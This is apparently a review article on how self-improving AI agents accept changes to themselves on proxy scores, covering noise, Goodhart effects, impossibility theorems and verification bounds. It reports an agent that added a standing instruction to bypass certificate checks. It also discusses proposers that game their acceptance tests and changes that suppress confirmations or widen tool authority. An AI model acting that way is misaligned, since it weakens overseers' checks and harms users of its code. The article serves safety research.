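# Accepting changes on proxy scores in self-improving AI systems, and how harmful changes get through

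## How a self-improving system decides which changes to keep

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to itself, tries them out and keeps some of them. Most current examples are agents, in which a large language model repeatedly reads the state of its surroundings and acts through software tools until it meets a stopping condition. Such an agent can rewrite its instructions, its notes on how to do its work, the code around the model, or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Some proposed changes are bad, so every self-improving system needs a procedure for deciding which to keep, which researchers call an acceptance rule or a gate.

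Designers want the rule to keep a change only if it will make the system better at the work people later give it, but they can rarely measure that in advance. Many rules therefore use a proxy signal, a measurable score that stands in for that outcome, such as a rating from another language model, the results of tests that the system itself wrote, or the share of tasks it solves on a small benchmark. A change can raise such a score and still make the system worse at its tasks or less safe.

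Research on how self-improving systems accept changes is very new. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026. Most experiments on acceptance rules come from preprints of 2025 and 2026, each by a single team.

### One round of the loop

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a round into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation, and illustrates it with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent finds this habit in its records and drafts a new line for its prompt that requires a test run before every submission. The draft is a candidate change, meaning a modification that would persist if adopted, and the current prompt is the incumbent. The system tries the candidate on coding tasks that it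 did not use in the diagnosis. If the candidate passes the acceptance rule, the new line stays in the prompt for all later work; otherwise the incumbent remains and the next round starts from it. A reminder that the agent gives itself for only one submission is not a self-modification in this sense, because it does not persist after the task.

Real loops have more components. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes one in which the agent first chooses whether to try a new approach, refine the current solution or debug it. One component then picks stored skills that might help, another writes the code, and a benchmark evaluator runs the result and returns feedback. A last component, the skill writer, records lessons for future rounds. The evaluator scores the solution, but the agent decides whether to write a skill, so a single round can produce two lasting changes supported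 by quite different evidence.

A self-improving system can change anything from a sentence in a prompt, the smallest unit, to the model itself. It can also change skill documents, which are written procedures, often with code attached, that the agent loads when they are relevant to a task. Prompts and skills are part of the harness, which is all the prompts, rules, tools and code around a fixed model. Some agents edit the harness code directly. Other systems change the model's weights, for example by sampling many solutions from the model, keeping those that reach the correct answer and training the model on them. *Masked Erosion* (2026) groups systems that rewrite code or harnesses with systems that only tune prompts or context, because they share an acceptance step.

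A system can also change the way it makes changes. Pu and colleagues extend their coding example to an agent that revises the rule by which it selects training data, and then to one that revises the procedure for revising that rule. *Hyperagents* (2026) tests a working system of this type, in which the component that proposes modifications can itself be modified. In all three versions of the coding example, the agent cannot change the acceptance criteria. If it could, its score might rise only because the test had become easier.

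The decision to accept a change matters more than an ordinary decision about an answer because its effects last. Chen and colleagues order the forms of self-improvement by how long they persist. A revised answer disappears when the episode ends, a weight update made during use may last a session, and changes to the harness or to skills accumulate indefinitely. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) presents its own self-improving system and includes a census of others in an appendix. One criterion for entry is persistence, meaning that the modified system must be the starting point of the next round. In such systems, an accepted error becomes part of the system that proposes the next change.

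*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can perpetuate an error through its memory. The agent may retrieve a stored error and repeat it. It may also infer a faulty rule, act on it, and then draw lessons with the same fault from the resulting records. Those lessons are a new copy of the error, which would remain even if the original entry were deleted.

Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with the Hyperagents system. Some benchmark tasks used self-signed certificates, which fail the usual check that a program is talking to the right server. The component that proposes changes responded by adding a standing instruction to bypass the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks they had not seen before, and they continued to do so after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Selecting changes by score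 can remove such an instruction only if it lowers the score on some task.

Some systems can undo changes they have already accepted. *MemSkill* (2026) stores a snapshot of its skill collection after every round and returns to the best earlier snapshot whenever the new collection performs worse. This limits the damage from a bad update only when the damage lowers the score the system uses.

### From proof to measured scores

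The strictest acceptance rule in the literature is also one of the oldest. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own initial code and a utility function u, typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life. A proof searcher, itself part of the code, generates pairs consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof. It stops when a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

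u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(continue with the present code)

The machine hands control to the rewrite only then. The right-hand side is hard to beat because keeping the present code also means continuing the search, so its utility already includes any better rewrite that the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that an accepted change is globally optimal relative to the axioms and the utility function, not just an improvement on the current state. He also gives a relaxed version with "≥" in place of ">", under which the machine accepts any change that it can prove will not lower utility.

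The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements cannot be proved from its axioms, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Others would need more time or memory to prove than the machine has. If the axioms are correct and u matches what the designers want, this rule never adopts a harmful change and errs only by missing improvements. Nobody had built a practical version when *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* appeared in 2006.

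In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that rewrites its own code without first proving that a change will help. They argue that nobody can prove in advance whether a change such as a new testing tool will help a coding agent, because that depends on how the underlying model was trained and on the tasks the agent meets, so one has to build the changed agent and test it. The system starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files, and a model whose weights never change. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A language model reads the parent's benchmark results and proposes a feature, the parent writes the feature into its own code, and the system tests the resulting child. To save money, it tests in stages. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from open-source software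 projects, every child is tested on 10 tasks, those that can still edit code are tested on 50 more, and only a few of the strongest go on to 200.

A child enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase, whatever its score. The system uses the score later, when it chooses parents. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), an agent's chance of selection is proportional to σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where s is its score, c is the number of children it already has, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Given equal numbers of children, an agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth. A low-scoring child therefore stays in the archive but seldom has children of its own.

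Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. A separate run raised it from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored below its parent, so a rule requiring a higher score each time would have ended that line. But in a comparison run that ignored the score and kept no archive, each working child replaced its parent, and He notes that the score started at 20% and never got above 23.3%. That is one run, and mathematical analysis is needed to work out how much of the main run's gain came from selection among variable edits.

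Zhang and colleagues use a benchmark score here in place of the proof, on the stated assumption that an agent that codes better is also better at modifying itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that an agent's own score correlates only weakly with how good its descendants become. Their system rates an agent by pooling its passes and failures with those of all its descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places both systems in one line of development that continues with Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task.

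Archives and family trees aside, most of these systems accept a candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent. *Masked Erosion* calls this rule greedy. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates checkers for other agents' work, uses almost exactly this rule. Its developers split the tasks into three sets before the loop begins. In each round, the system tries one edit. A mechanical filter first rejects edits that mention a particular task or benchmark. The system then keeps the edit only if the checkers agree with official verdicts more often on the validation tasks than they did before. It kept an edit in four of 32 rounds.

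The greedy rule has the same form as Schmidhuber's theorem, but it compares measured scores instead of utilities. A score comes from a limited number of runs, so a candidate can win by luck, and it covers only what the benchmark tests. The rule also compares the candidate only with the incumbent, ignoring what a longer search might have found. Accepting ties under the relaxed "≥" is riskier too, because two equal measured scores may hide a loss that a proof of no harm would rule out. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits safety or robustness, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

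### What a rule can use as evidence

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that drive self-improvement from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, the results of running code, learned or prompted judges, and a model's assessment of itself. They observe that systems with stronger signals have shown greater improvement, but they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Almost no working system has a proof for a change to itself, so acceptance rules use the weaker signals, separately or together.

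An LLM judge is a language model that rates outputs or changes, often without a correct answer to compare them with. Judging an edit takes little compute because the edit doesn't have to be run. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses a judge to catch edits that merely fit the test tasks. The judge is given the difference between parent and child, along with a short diagnosis, and returns a risk between 0 and 1. The system rejects the edit if the risk exceeds a threshold. The developers withhold the detailed record of the failure that prompted the edit, because the judge accepted every edit when it was shown a real failure. Any edit that addressed the failure could pass as principled.

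A self-report is a score that the system produces about itself, including the results of tests it wrote. Running code normally gives stronger evidence than an opinion, but here the same model wrote both the code and the test. If it misread the task, both may contain the same mistake, which would let the code pass. Chen and colleagues describe self-written tests as noisy and prone to share the errors of the code they check.

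An aggregate benchmark score reduces the results on many tasks to one number, usually the share solved. The tasks and checks come from outside the system, so it isn't judged by tests it wrote itself, but the score doesn't show which tasks changed. In the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, He found that a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, for a net gain of about one. Some of these reversals are surely due to chance, because the developers ran each agent only once on each task. Still, an edit that repairs one task and breaks none raises the score by the same amount as an edit that repairs 7 and breaks 6.

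Task-level evidence shows the outcomes of the current agent and the candidate, the agent with the proposed change, for each task separately, checked against something the candidate does not control. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) splits the effect of a change into its contribution on tasks the current agent fails and its effect on tasks the current agent already succeeds at. A candidate qualifies if the contribution on the failed tasks reaches a set minimum and the effect on the successful ones stays within a set limit.

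*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate. When an agent writes itself a new behavioural rule, an outside program applies the rule and replays up to three recorded failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions where some measure had been good. The rule must raise its target measure by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one failure, and no measure in any replayed session may drop by 0.05 or more. Replay led to 383 rejections. In 211 of them (55%), the new rule had improved the failure it was written for but degraded a case that used to work. A gate that checked only the original failure would have let all 211 through. It is less certain how many of them would have done lasting harm, because agents vary from run to run, so a difference near the 0.05 margin can be noise,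 and the developers did not measure how often a repeated replay gives the same verdict.

Even results on every task can miss a change in what the agent is permitted to do. For example, an agent that stops asking for confirmation before it deletes files may solve exactly the same tasks as before. Safety metadata is attached to a candidate and records the permissions it needs, the safeguards it touches, its origin, the safety tests it has passed and how to undo it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends narrowing, quarantining or reviewing a candidate that preserves task performance but widens the agent's authority over tools, suppresses a required confirmation or weakens refusals. The survey also recommends that gates check past refusals and failures before they grant a stored lesson wider authority, but it describes this as a governance requirement, not an established defence.

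### Counting a rule's errors

A harmful change is a candidate that makes the intended outcome worse, in task performance or in safety. "How often does the rule let harm through?" sounds like one question, but it has several answers, depending on what one divides by. Suppose a system proposes 100 candidates, and an observer with perfect knowledge sorts them:

| True effect | Proposed | Accepted | Rejected |
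|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Neutral | 70 | 28 | 42 |
| Harms | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 42 | 58 |

The harmful acceptance rate is the share of harmful candidates that the rule accepts, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The harmful share of adoptions is the share of accepted candidates that are harmful, here 6 of 42, or 14%. A false adoption is an accepted change that brings no real improvement, whether neutral or harmful, and 34 of the 42 accepted changes (81%) are false adoptions. On the same day, the rule also rejects 2 of the 10 helpful candidates, so it misses 20% of the improvements.

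The harmful acceptance rate and the harmful share of adoptions also respond differently to the quality of the proposals. If the system instead proposes 40 harmful and 50 neutral candidates, with the same 10 helpful ones, and the rule accepts each type at the same rate as before, it accepts 12 harmful, 20 neutral and 8 helpful changes. The harmful acceptance rate is still 30%, but the harmful share of adoptions has doubled to 30%. The same rule can therefore accept more harmful changes because the proposals got worse, and two studies with different proposers can report different harmful shares for equally good rules.

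Published studies use all of these denominators and some others, and a rate's name does not always make clear which one it uses. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a study of agents that process credit applications, counts an admitted change as a false admission only if it increased true error. In the example, that definition would give 6 cases, while counting every adopted change without real benefit gives 34. The 55% reported by Tayebati and colleagues is a share of rejected candidates, so it measures only what their gate stopped. *Veritas* reports four edits kept in 32 rounds, an acceptance rate that does not by itself measure harm. The later sections therefore state which rate each study reports.

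## What mathematical analysis shows about accepting changes on a proxy score

An acceptance rule can let harmful changes through even when its score is right on average and nothing in the system is trying to exploit it. Mathematical analysis shows how large these errors must be under certain assumptions, some of which fit self-improving systems in practice much better than others.

### Noise and the optimizer's curse

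Suppose each candidate changes a system's true performance by Δ percentage points, where Δ is normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. About 69% of the candidates are then harmful. The system observes only M = Δ + ε, where ε is noise from the limited number of test runs, independent of Δ, with mean 0 and standard deviation 4.

One candidate shows a gain of 3 points. Measured changes differ between candidates partly because the true changes differ (variance 2² = 4) and partly because of noise (variance 4² = 16), so real differences account for only 4/20, or a fifth, of the variance. With normal distributions, the best estimate of the true change therefore lies a fifth of the way from the average candidate's −1 to the measured +3:

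E[Δ | M = 3] = −1 + 0.2 × (3 − (−1)) = −0.2

The remaining uncertainty in this estimate has a standard deviation of √(4 × 16/20) ≈ 1.8, so a candidate that appears to gain 3 points has about a 54% probability of doing harm (Δ < 0). A candidate's expected true change is positive only if its apparent gain exceeds 4 points.

The greedy rule would accept 41% of these candidates, with an average gain of 3.2 points on the proxy score but an average true loss of 0.15. It would accept 32% of the harmful candidates and reject 38% of the improvements, and 53% of the changes it adopted would be harmful.

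A system that tests several candidates and keeps the best one gets an even more exaggerated score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates by how much the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here h² is the share of the variance that reflects real differences (0.2 in the example), σ is the standard deviation of the measured changes, and κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate (about 1.54 for ten candidates). With the numbers above, the best of ten has a measured gain of about 5.9 points but a real gain of 0.4. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse. The winner of a noisy comparison usually owes part of its score to luck, which does not carry over to later work. The full formula has a second term, which averages zero if the system scores its candidates on fresh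 tasks.

Filtering by score can add to the exaggeration when most proposals are harmful. The same paper considers a candidate whose true effect is a loss of e points, measured with noise of standard deviation e. The error averages zero over all measurements, but it averages about 1.53e over the positive measurements, which are the only ones that lead the rule to accept the candidate. Accepted candidates of this kind therefore show an average gain of about half of e, even though their true effect is a loss of e.

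The example gives a bad result because it assumes that the noise is large compared with the real differences between candidates and that the average candidate is harmful. The first assumption probably holds for many loops. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, while the typical edit that He found in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs had a net effect of about one task in 58. Whether the average candidate is harmful depends on the proposer. If the mean true change were 0 instead of −1, a positive score would still exaggerate the gain, but the expected true change would also be positive.

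More test runs reduce the problem. Four times as many runs would halve the noise, and the candidate that shows +3 would then have an expected true gain of 1 point and a 24% chance of being harmful. Statistical acceptance rules build on this, and a later section covers experiments with them. Even without extra runs, a higher score in this model always implies a higher expected true change, so the top-scoring candidate is still the best choice.

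### When the score omits part of the goal

That reassurance does not hold if the score leaves out something that matters. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who distinguish four forms. The regressional form is the noise effect just described. In the extremal form, a relation between score and goal that held for ordinary candidates breaks down at unusually high scores. In the causal form, a change raises the score without affecting whatever made the score a good guide. In the adversarial form, the proposer exploits the measure. The last three can occur even when the score has no noise.

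Suppose the goal is the sum of speed, which the benchmark measures perfectly, and safety, which it ignores. Suppose also that among the candidates, each point gained in speed comes with an average loss of 1.5 points of safety, because the easiest way to save time is to skip checks. A candidate that shows +3 then has an expected true change of 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, and rerunning the benchmark would only confirm the +3. A candidate that shows +6 has an expected true change of 6 − 9 = −3, so a stricter threshold or a search through more candidates increases the expected damage, whereas both would help if the benchmark's only error were random noise.

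An incomplete score can still select good changes. If each point of speed reduced safety by only half a point, the candidate with +3 would have an expected true gain of 1.5. The outcome depends on how the measured and omitted parts vary together among the candidates that the system proposes. The instruction to bypass certificate checks in the Hyperagents experiment is an example of an unfavourable relation between them.

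### Accuracy on the changes actually proposed

Developers often validate a score by checking that it ranks a varied collection of agents correctly. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, show that a score can pass this check and still be wrong about every change a system proposes. They compare two differences between the current policy π, meaning a fixed way of acting, and a proposed replacement π′:

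Δ_V = J_V(π′) − J_V(π)

Δ_* = J(π′; M[π′]) − J(π; M[π])

J_V is the proxy score and J is performance in real use. M[π] is the world with π operating in it, including any responses from other drivers, players or programs. Improvement Fidelity is the degree to which Δ_V agrees with Δ_* across the replacements the system proposes, weighted by how often it proposes each one.

If the score is within ε of the true value for every policy, the measured change is off by at most 2ε, so it has the right sign whenever the true change is larger than that. Accuracy on average gives no such protection, and the proof needs only a list of policies with two neighbours swapped. With ten policies, and values in ninths:

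| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The score is accurate on average, with a mean error of 2/90 (about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1) and a rank correlation with the true values of 1 − 12/990 (about 0.99). Suppose that the system holds policy 6 and always proposes policy 5. Every proposal then raises the score by one ninth but lowers the true value by one ninth. A longer list of policies can bring the average accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect, but every proposal would still be harmful. Under the greedy rule, the system would also not undo the error, because returning to policy 6 would lower the score.

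This result assumes that the system proposes exactly the changes that the score gets wrong. There are 90 possible moves from one of the ten policies to another, and the score has the wrong sign for only two of them, so a system that proposed moves at random would rarely propose either one. Real proposers fall between these extremes, and one that has learned which edits raise the score may favour edits that the score overrates.

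Wang and colleagues also bound the damage from such a mismatch. If a developer calibrates the score on one population of changes P and the system proposes from another population Q, the average error on the two differs by at most

√(Var_P(error) × χ²(Q‖P))

where χ² measures how far the proposals depart from the calibration set. The bound is useful only when the two are similar. With all 90 moves as the calibration set, policy 6 to policy 5 as the only proposal, and the share of wrong signs as the error, it allows a difference of 1.39, which rules out nothing because a share can't exceed 1.

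The researchers then looked for disagreements between proxy scores and deployment results in simulation. They set up 90 decisions, each with a current policy and a fixed set of candidates, in Leduc and Kuhn poker, two very small card games, and in Melting Pot, a suite of games with several agents. In 51 of the 90, none of the options with the highest proxy score was among the best in deployment. Such an option may still have improved on the current policy, but by less than another candidate would have, so 51 is not a count of harmful changes.

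A separate Leduc experiment comes closer to measuring harm. Among candidates with a positive proxy score, 2.5% lowered performance when the other player's response was limited to one step, and 51.7% did after eight steps of adaptation. A rule that accepted every positive score would therefore adopt few harmful changes in the first case, but about half of the changes it adopted in the second would be harmful, even though the score itself did not change.

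How far this carries over depends on whether the agent's environment reacts to it. Trading partners and attackers change their behaviour in response to a new agent, but a software repository does not. The simulations tested policies for games and driving, not edits to a language-model agent, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs in such agents.

Testing every candidate under realistic conditions would solve much of the problem but often takes too many resources. The same researchers propose PIVOT-KG, a procedure for choosing which candidates to test this way. It starts with a statistical model of the correction Δ_* − Δ_V, fitted to a separate set of changes for which both values are known. It then picks the candidate whose test would most reduce expected regret per unit of resources used, where regret is the shortfall against the best option, including no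 change. The test runs the candidate and the current policy from the same starting state with the same random events, which removes some of the noise from the measured difference between them. After each test, the procedure updates its estimates for all candidates, and when the testing budget runs out, it chooses the option with the highest estimate.

The experiments compared PIVOT-KG with spreading the same number of tests without regard to the decision. In Leduc poker, PIVOT-KG cut regret from 0.046 to 0.009. In Kuhn poker the two methods were almost equal, and in the main Melting Pot comparison the uncertainty was too large to tell which was better. PIVOT-KG did worse in a secondary Melting Pot comparison. Its clearest success came in a driving simulator with eight candidates and four tests, where regret fell from 0.0435 to 0.0055 over 120 decisions, but earlier versions of that experiment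 had shown no clear difference at their main budgets. Choosing tests well helps if the chosen tests are precise enough to settle the decision. In many of the game decisions, PIVOT-KG tested the right candidates, but its own model estimated that the noise was much larger than the gap between them.

### Evidence that barely separates good changes from bad

PIVOT-KG relies on tests in conditions close to real use. A system that judges candidates only by what it can see itself, such as its code, its own tests and its past results, may lack the information for a reliable decision. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit for decisions made this way. Let P₊ be the distribution of all the evidence the system can see when a candidate does not make things worse, and P₋ the distribution when it does. The total variation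 distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ give to the same event. It is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution in both cases and 1 if the evidence separates them perfectly.

The bound takes two steps to derive. A rule accepts when the evidence falls in some set A, so it accepts good candidates with probability P₊(A) and bad ones with probability P₋(A). By definition, these probabilities differ by at most TV. If α is the rate of false rejection and β the rate of false acceptance, then P₊(A) = 1 − α and P₋(A) = β, which gives

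α + β ≥ 1 − TV

With a distance of 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one is 0.4 or more.

Suppose the only evidence is whether a candidate passes the agent's own tests, and that 95% of good candidates and 75% of bad ones pass. The distance between the test results of good and bad candidates is the difference between these rates, 0.2. A rule that accepts every pass rejects only 5% of good candidates but accepts 75% of bad ones. Rejecting some passes at random would let through fewer bad candidates but also reject more good ones, and the two error rates become equal at about 44%. Increasing the distance requires new evidence, so asking a model to reconsider the same test results doesn't help.

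The theorem holds for any evidence, including an external benchmark, but it has force only when the distance is small. Guo and colleagues note that evidence from within the system can be informative. Self-written tests that reliably catch crashes have a large distance for crashes, though perhaps a tiny one for misread instructions. Finding out whether a particular loop has this problem requires candidate changes whose true effects someone has established independently. Guo and colleagues propose a hidden external audit called SEAL as a remedy, which is covered with the experiments on self-written tests.

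### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Even with perfect evidence, no gate that must evaluate arbitrary programs can be both sound, meaning it accepts only improvements, and complete, meaning it accepts every improvement. Moser and colleagues show this by treating agents as computer programs with a very simple true score, which is 1 if the program halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Their gate V takes the incumbent p and a candidate q and must always halt with a decision.

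The proof constructs a candidate program whose score contradicts the gate's decision. Let p be a program with score 0. The candidate q runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and the gate has accepted a change that is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement.

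Moser and colleagues extend the argument to procedures that need only find one improvement in a list of proposals, and to randomized gates that may err in up to a third of cases. Hiding the gate from the proposer makes the bad candidate harder to construct but doesn't remove it. A gate can easily be sound (accept only real improvements) by rejecting everything, or complete (accept every real improvement) by accepting everything. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is sound, but for this score it must miss infinitely many real improvements. The theorem covers only automatic procedures, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a human.

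The researchers acknowledge that the result for a single gate is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. The impossibility proof assumes that programs can run without a time limit, that a candidate can run the gate, and that the gate must give a correct verdict for every possible program. Working loops have time limits and finitely many candidates, and nobody expects their gates to be perfect. The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee but implies nothing about how often an ordinary gate errs. The assumption closest to practice is that the candidate can depend on the gate, because an agent may be able to read its acceptance test or learn to predict it.

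Time limits restore the guarantees in a weaker form. Suppose each candidate gets at most T steps, and the gate considers at most B candidates, each of which the proposer must produce within a fixed time. The gate can then run them all and return one that outscores the incumbent under the T-step limit, if any does. The self-referential trick fails because running the gate takes more than T steps, so a candidate that tries to run it times out and scores 0. But these guarantees apply to the time-limited score, and repeatedly improving that score can destroy the true score.

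To show this, Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that exchange slow correct answers for fast ones. With ten tasks, it runs as follows:

| Round | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Score under the limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
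| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each round makes the system fast at one task but unable to solve another. A gate that measures the score under the time limit without error accepts all five changes, and the system ends up able to solve half of what it could at the start. This is a case of Goodhart's law caused only by what the score leaves out, since the example has no noise and no adversary.

The example assumes that late answers have value. If users would never wait for them, the score under the time limit is the real goal and nothing has gone wrong. The other assumptions are ordinary, since benchmarks commonly impose time limits, but the example doesn't show how often real edits make this trade. The researchers recommend occasionally testing the system with a larger limit, which would expose the loss. It is still unknown how fast such losses can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of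 these tests.

### Errors that add up over many rounds

A gate with a small error rate can also fail because it makes many decisions. If it accepts each harmful proposal with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one of 300 such proposals is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, turns this concern into two conditions on a gate that works forever. Let δₙ be the probability that it accepts proposal n if that proposal is unsafe, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe:

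∑ δₙ < ∞ and ∑ TPRₙ = ∞

The condition on δₙ keeps the total risk finite, which leaves a positive chance that the gate never admits an unsafe change. The condition on TPRₙ requires the gate to keep accepting improvements, so a gate that rejects everything fails. An error rate that falls as 0.01/n² satisfies the risk condition, with a total of about 0.016, but a constant error rate, however small, violates it.

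The main theorem concerns gates that classify changes by measured features. It assumes that unsafe changes occur at every combination of feature values where safe ones do. A standard inequality then gives TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, where β is less than 1 and C depends on how strongly the two groups differ. If the gate reduces δₙ as a power of n fast enough to keep the total risk finite, the total of TPRₙ must also be finite, so the two conditions conflict.

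Suppose the evidence for safe and unsafe changes follows two normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart. The best possible classifier with a false acceptance rate of 1% accepts about 9% of safe changes. At a false acceptance rate of one in a million, it accepts about 9 in 100,000. If the false acceptance rates over a million rounds can add up to at most 1, it can accept at most about 87 safe changes. A gate that never accepts an unsafe change and accepts half of the safe ones would accept 500,000. These totals treat every proposal as unsafe when adding up risk and as safe when adding up benefit, so they compare gates but don't predict how many changes a real loop would adopt.

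Scrivens notes that the argument no longer works if the error rate falls very slowly, as 1/(n ln² n), even though its total is still finite. In that case, an optimal classifier may satisfy both conditions. The limit over a finite number of rounds still applies, but a classifier may be good enough for short deployments with a generous risk budget.

The assumption that matters most in practice is that the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap by the same amount in every round. A gate can reduce the overlap by collecting more evidence. Suppose it averages the results of independent test runs, so that the separation between safe and unsafe changes grows with the square root of the number of runs. Suppose also that it must accept half of the safe changes in every round n while its rate of accepting unsafe ones falls as 0.01/n². It then needs about four times as many runs in round 100 as in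 round 1, and about seven times as many in round 10,000. With this modest increase in testing, the expected total of unsafe changes accepted stays bounded while the total of safe ones keeps growing. More runs reduce only the overlap that comes from noise. If the tests omit the relevant harm, safe and unsafe changes look the same after any number of runs.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, treats these two sources of error separately. Lu's method for choosing a successor sets a limit on false selections over the whole run, accounting for how later proposals depend on earlier decisions. It also requires fresh paired tests and a separate allowance for the mismatch between test and deployment. Developers have to justify that allowance independently of the test scores, which contain no information about the mismatch.

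Scrivens's own solution replaces classification with a verified bound. Suppose a controller is safe with a margin m, for instance because a robot never comes closer than m to an obstacle, and moving the controller's weights by a distance x shifts its path by at most L × x. Any new weights within a distance m/L of the original weights must then be safe in the tested scenarios, and the gate can check this by measuring the distance, without running the controller. When the system reaches the edge of the safe region, it tests the current controller again and draws a new region around it.

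The distance check is itself a rule that accepts or rejects a candidate from measured features, although Scrivens presents classification and verification as strictly separate. The theorem does not apply to it because no unsafe weights lie inside the region, so the overlap assumption is false there. Classification and verification differ in the kind of evidence they use. The theory also assumes continuous changes to weights. Prompts, skills and code are discrete, so the theorem may not apply to them, and the distance check has no obvious counterpart for an edited line of code.

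*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that tested 18 classifier gates on a neural network with 240 weights, which steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. All 18 failed the two conditions. One gate, trained once on 200 examples, accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, little better than accepting changes at random. Another, retrained every 50 rounds, rejected everything after round 42. A deep network classified all its training examples correctly but still accepted many unsafe changes.

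These 18 failures are weaker evidence against gates in general than their number suggests. The classifiers assessed controllers from their weights without testing their behavior, while two safe-learning methods that ran full simulations accepted no unsafe changes. In a further test with well-separated artificial data, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones. Scrivens counts that as a failure too, because any constant error rate adds up to an infinite total, which can be shown without an experiment.

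The distance check accepted all 500 proposals in its main test without an error, but those proposals were about 30 times smaller than the ones used to test the classifiers. When tested on proposals as large as those, it accepted almost none. It also made some errors when Scrivens added obstacles to a simulated robot arm and let the system draw ten safe regions in succession. Four of five runs had no false acceptances, and the fifth had 6 in 400 checks. Those runs used an estimate of the constant L, and a correct bound would have prevented such errors.

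For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, L was again an estimate. During 200 steps of fine-tuning, the distance check passed 158 steps, and the other 42 passed a safety test with ten prompts. When the test had 50 prompts, it rejected 20 of the 49 steps that the distance check had not passed, and the final model failed. The distance check made most of the safety testing unnecessary, but what counted as "safe" still depended on the test's prompts.

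## Experiments in which an LLM judge decides what is kept

Many tasks have no automatic check, so developers often let an LLM judge decide which changes to keep. The judge scores outputs produced with and without a change, and the system keeps the change if the outputs produced with it score higher. This method can work only if the judge tends to score good outputs above bad ones.

### A judge that has to solve the task itself

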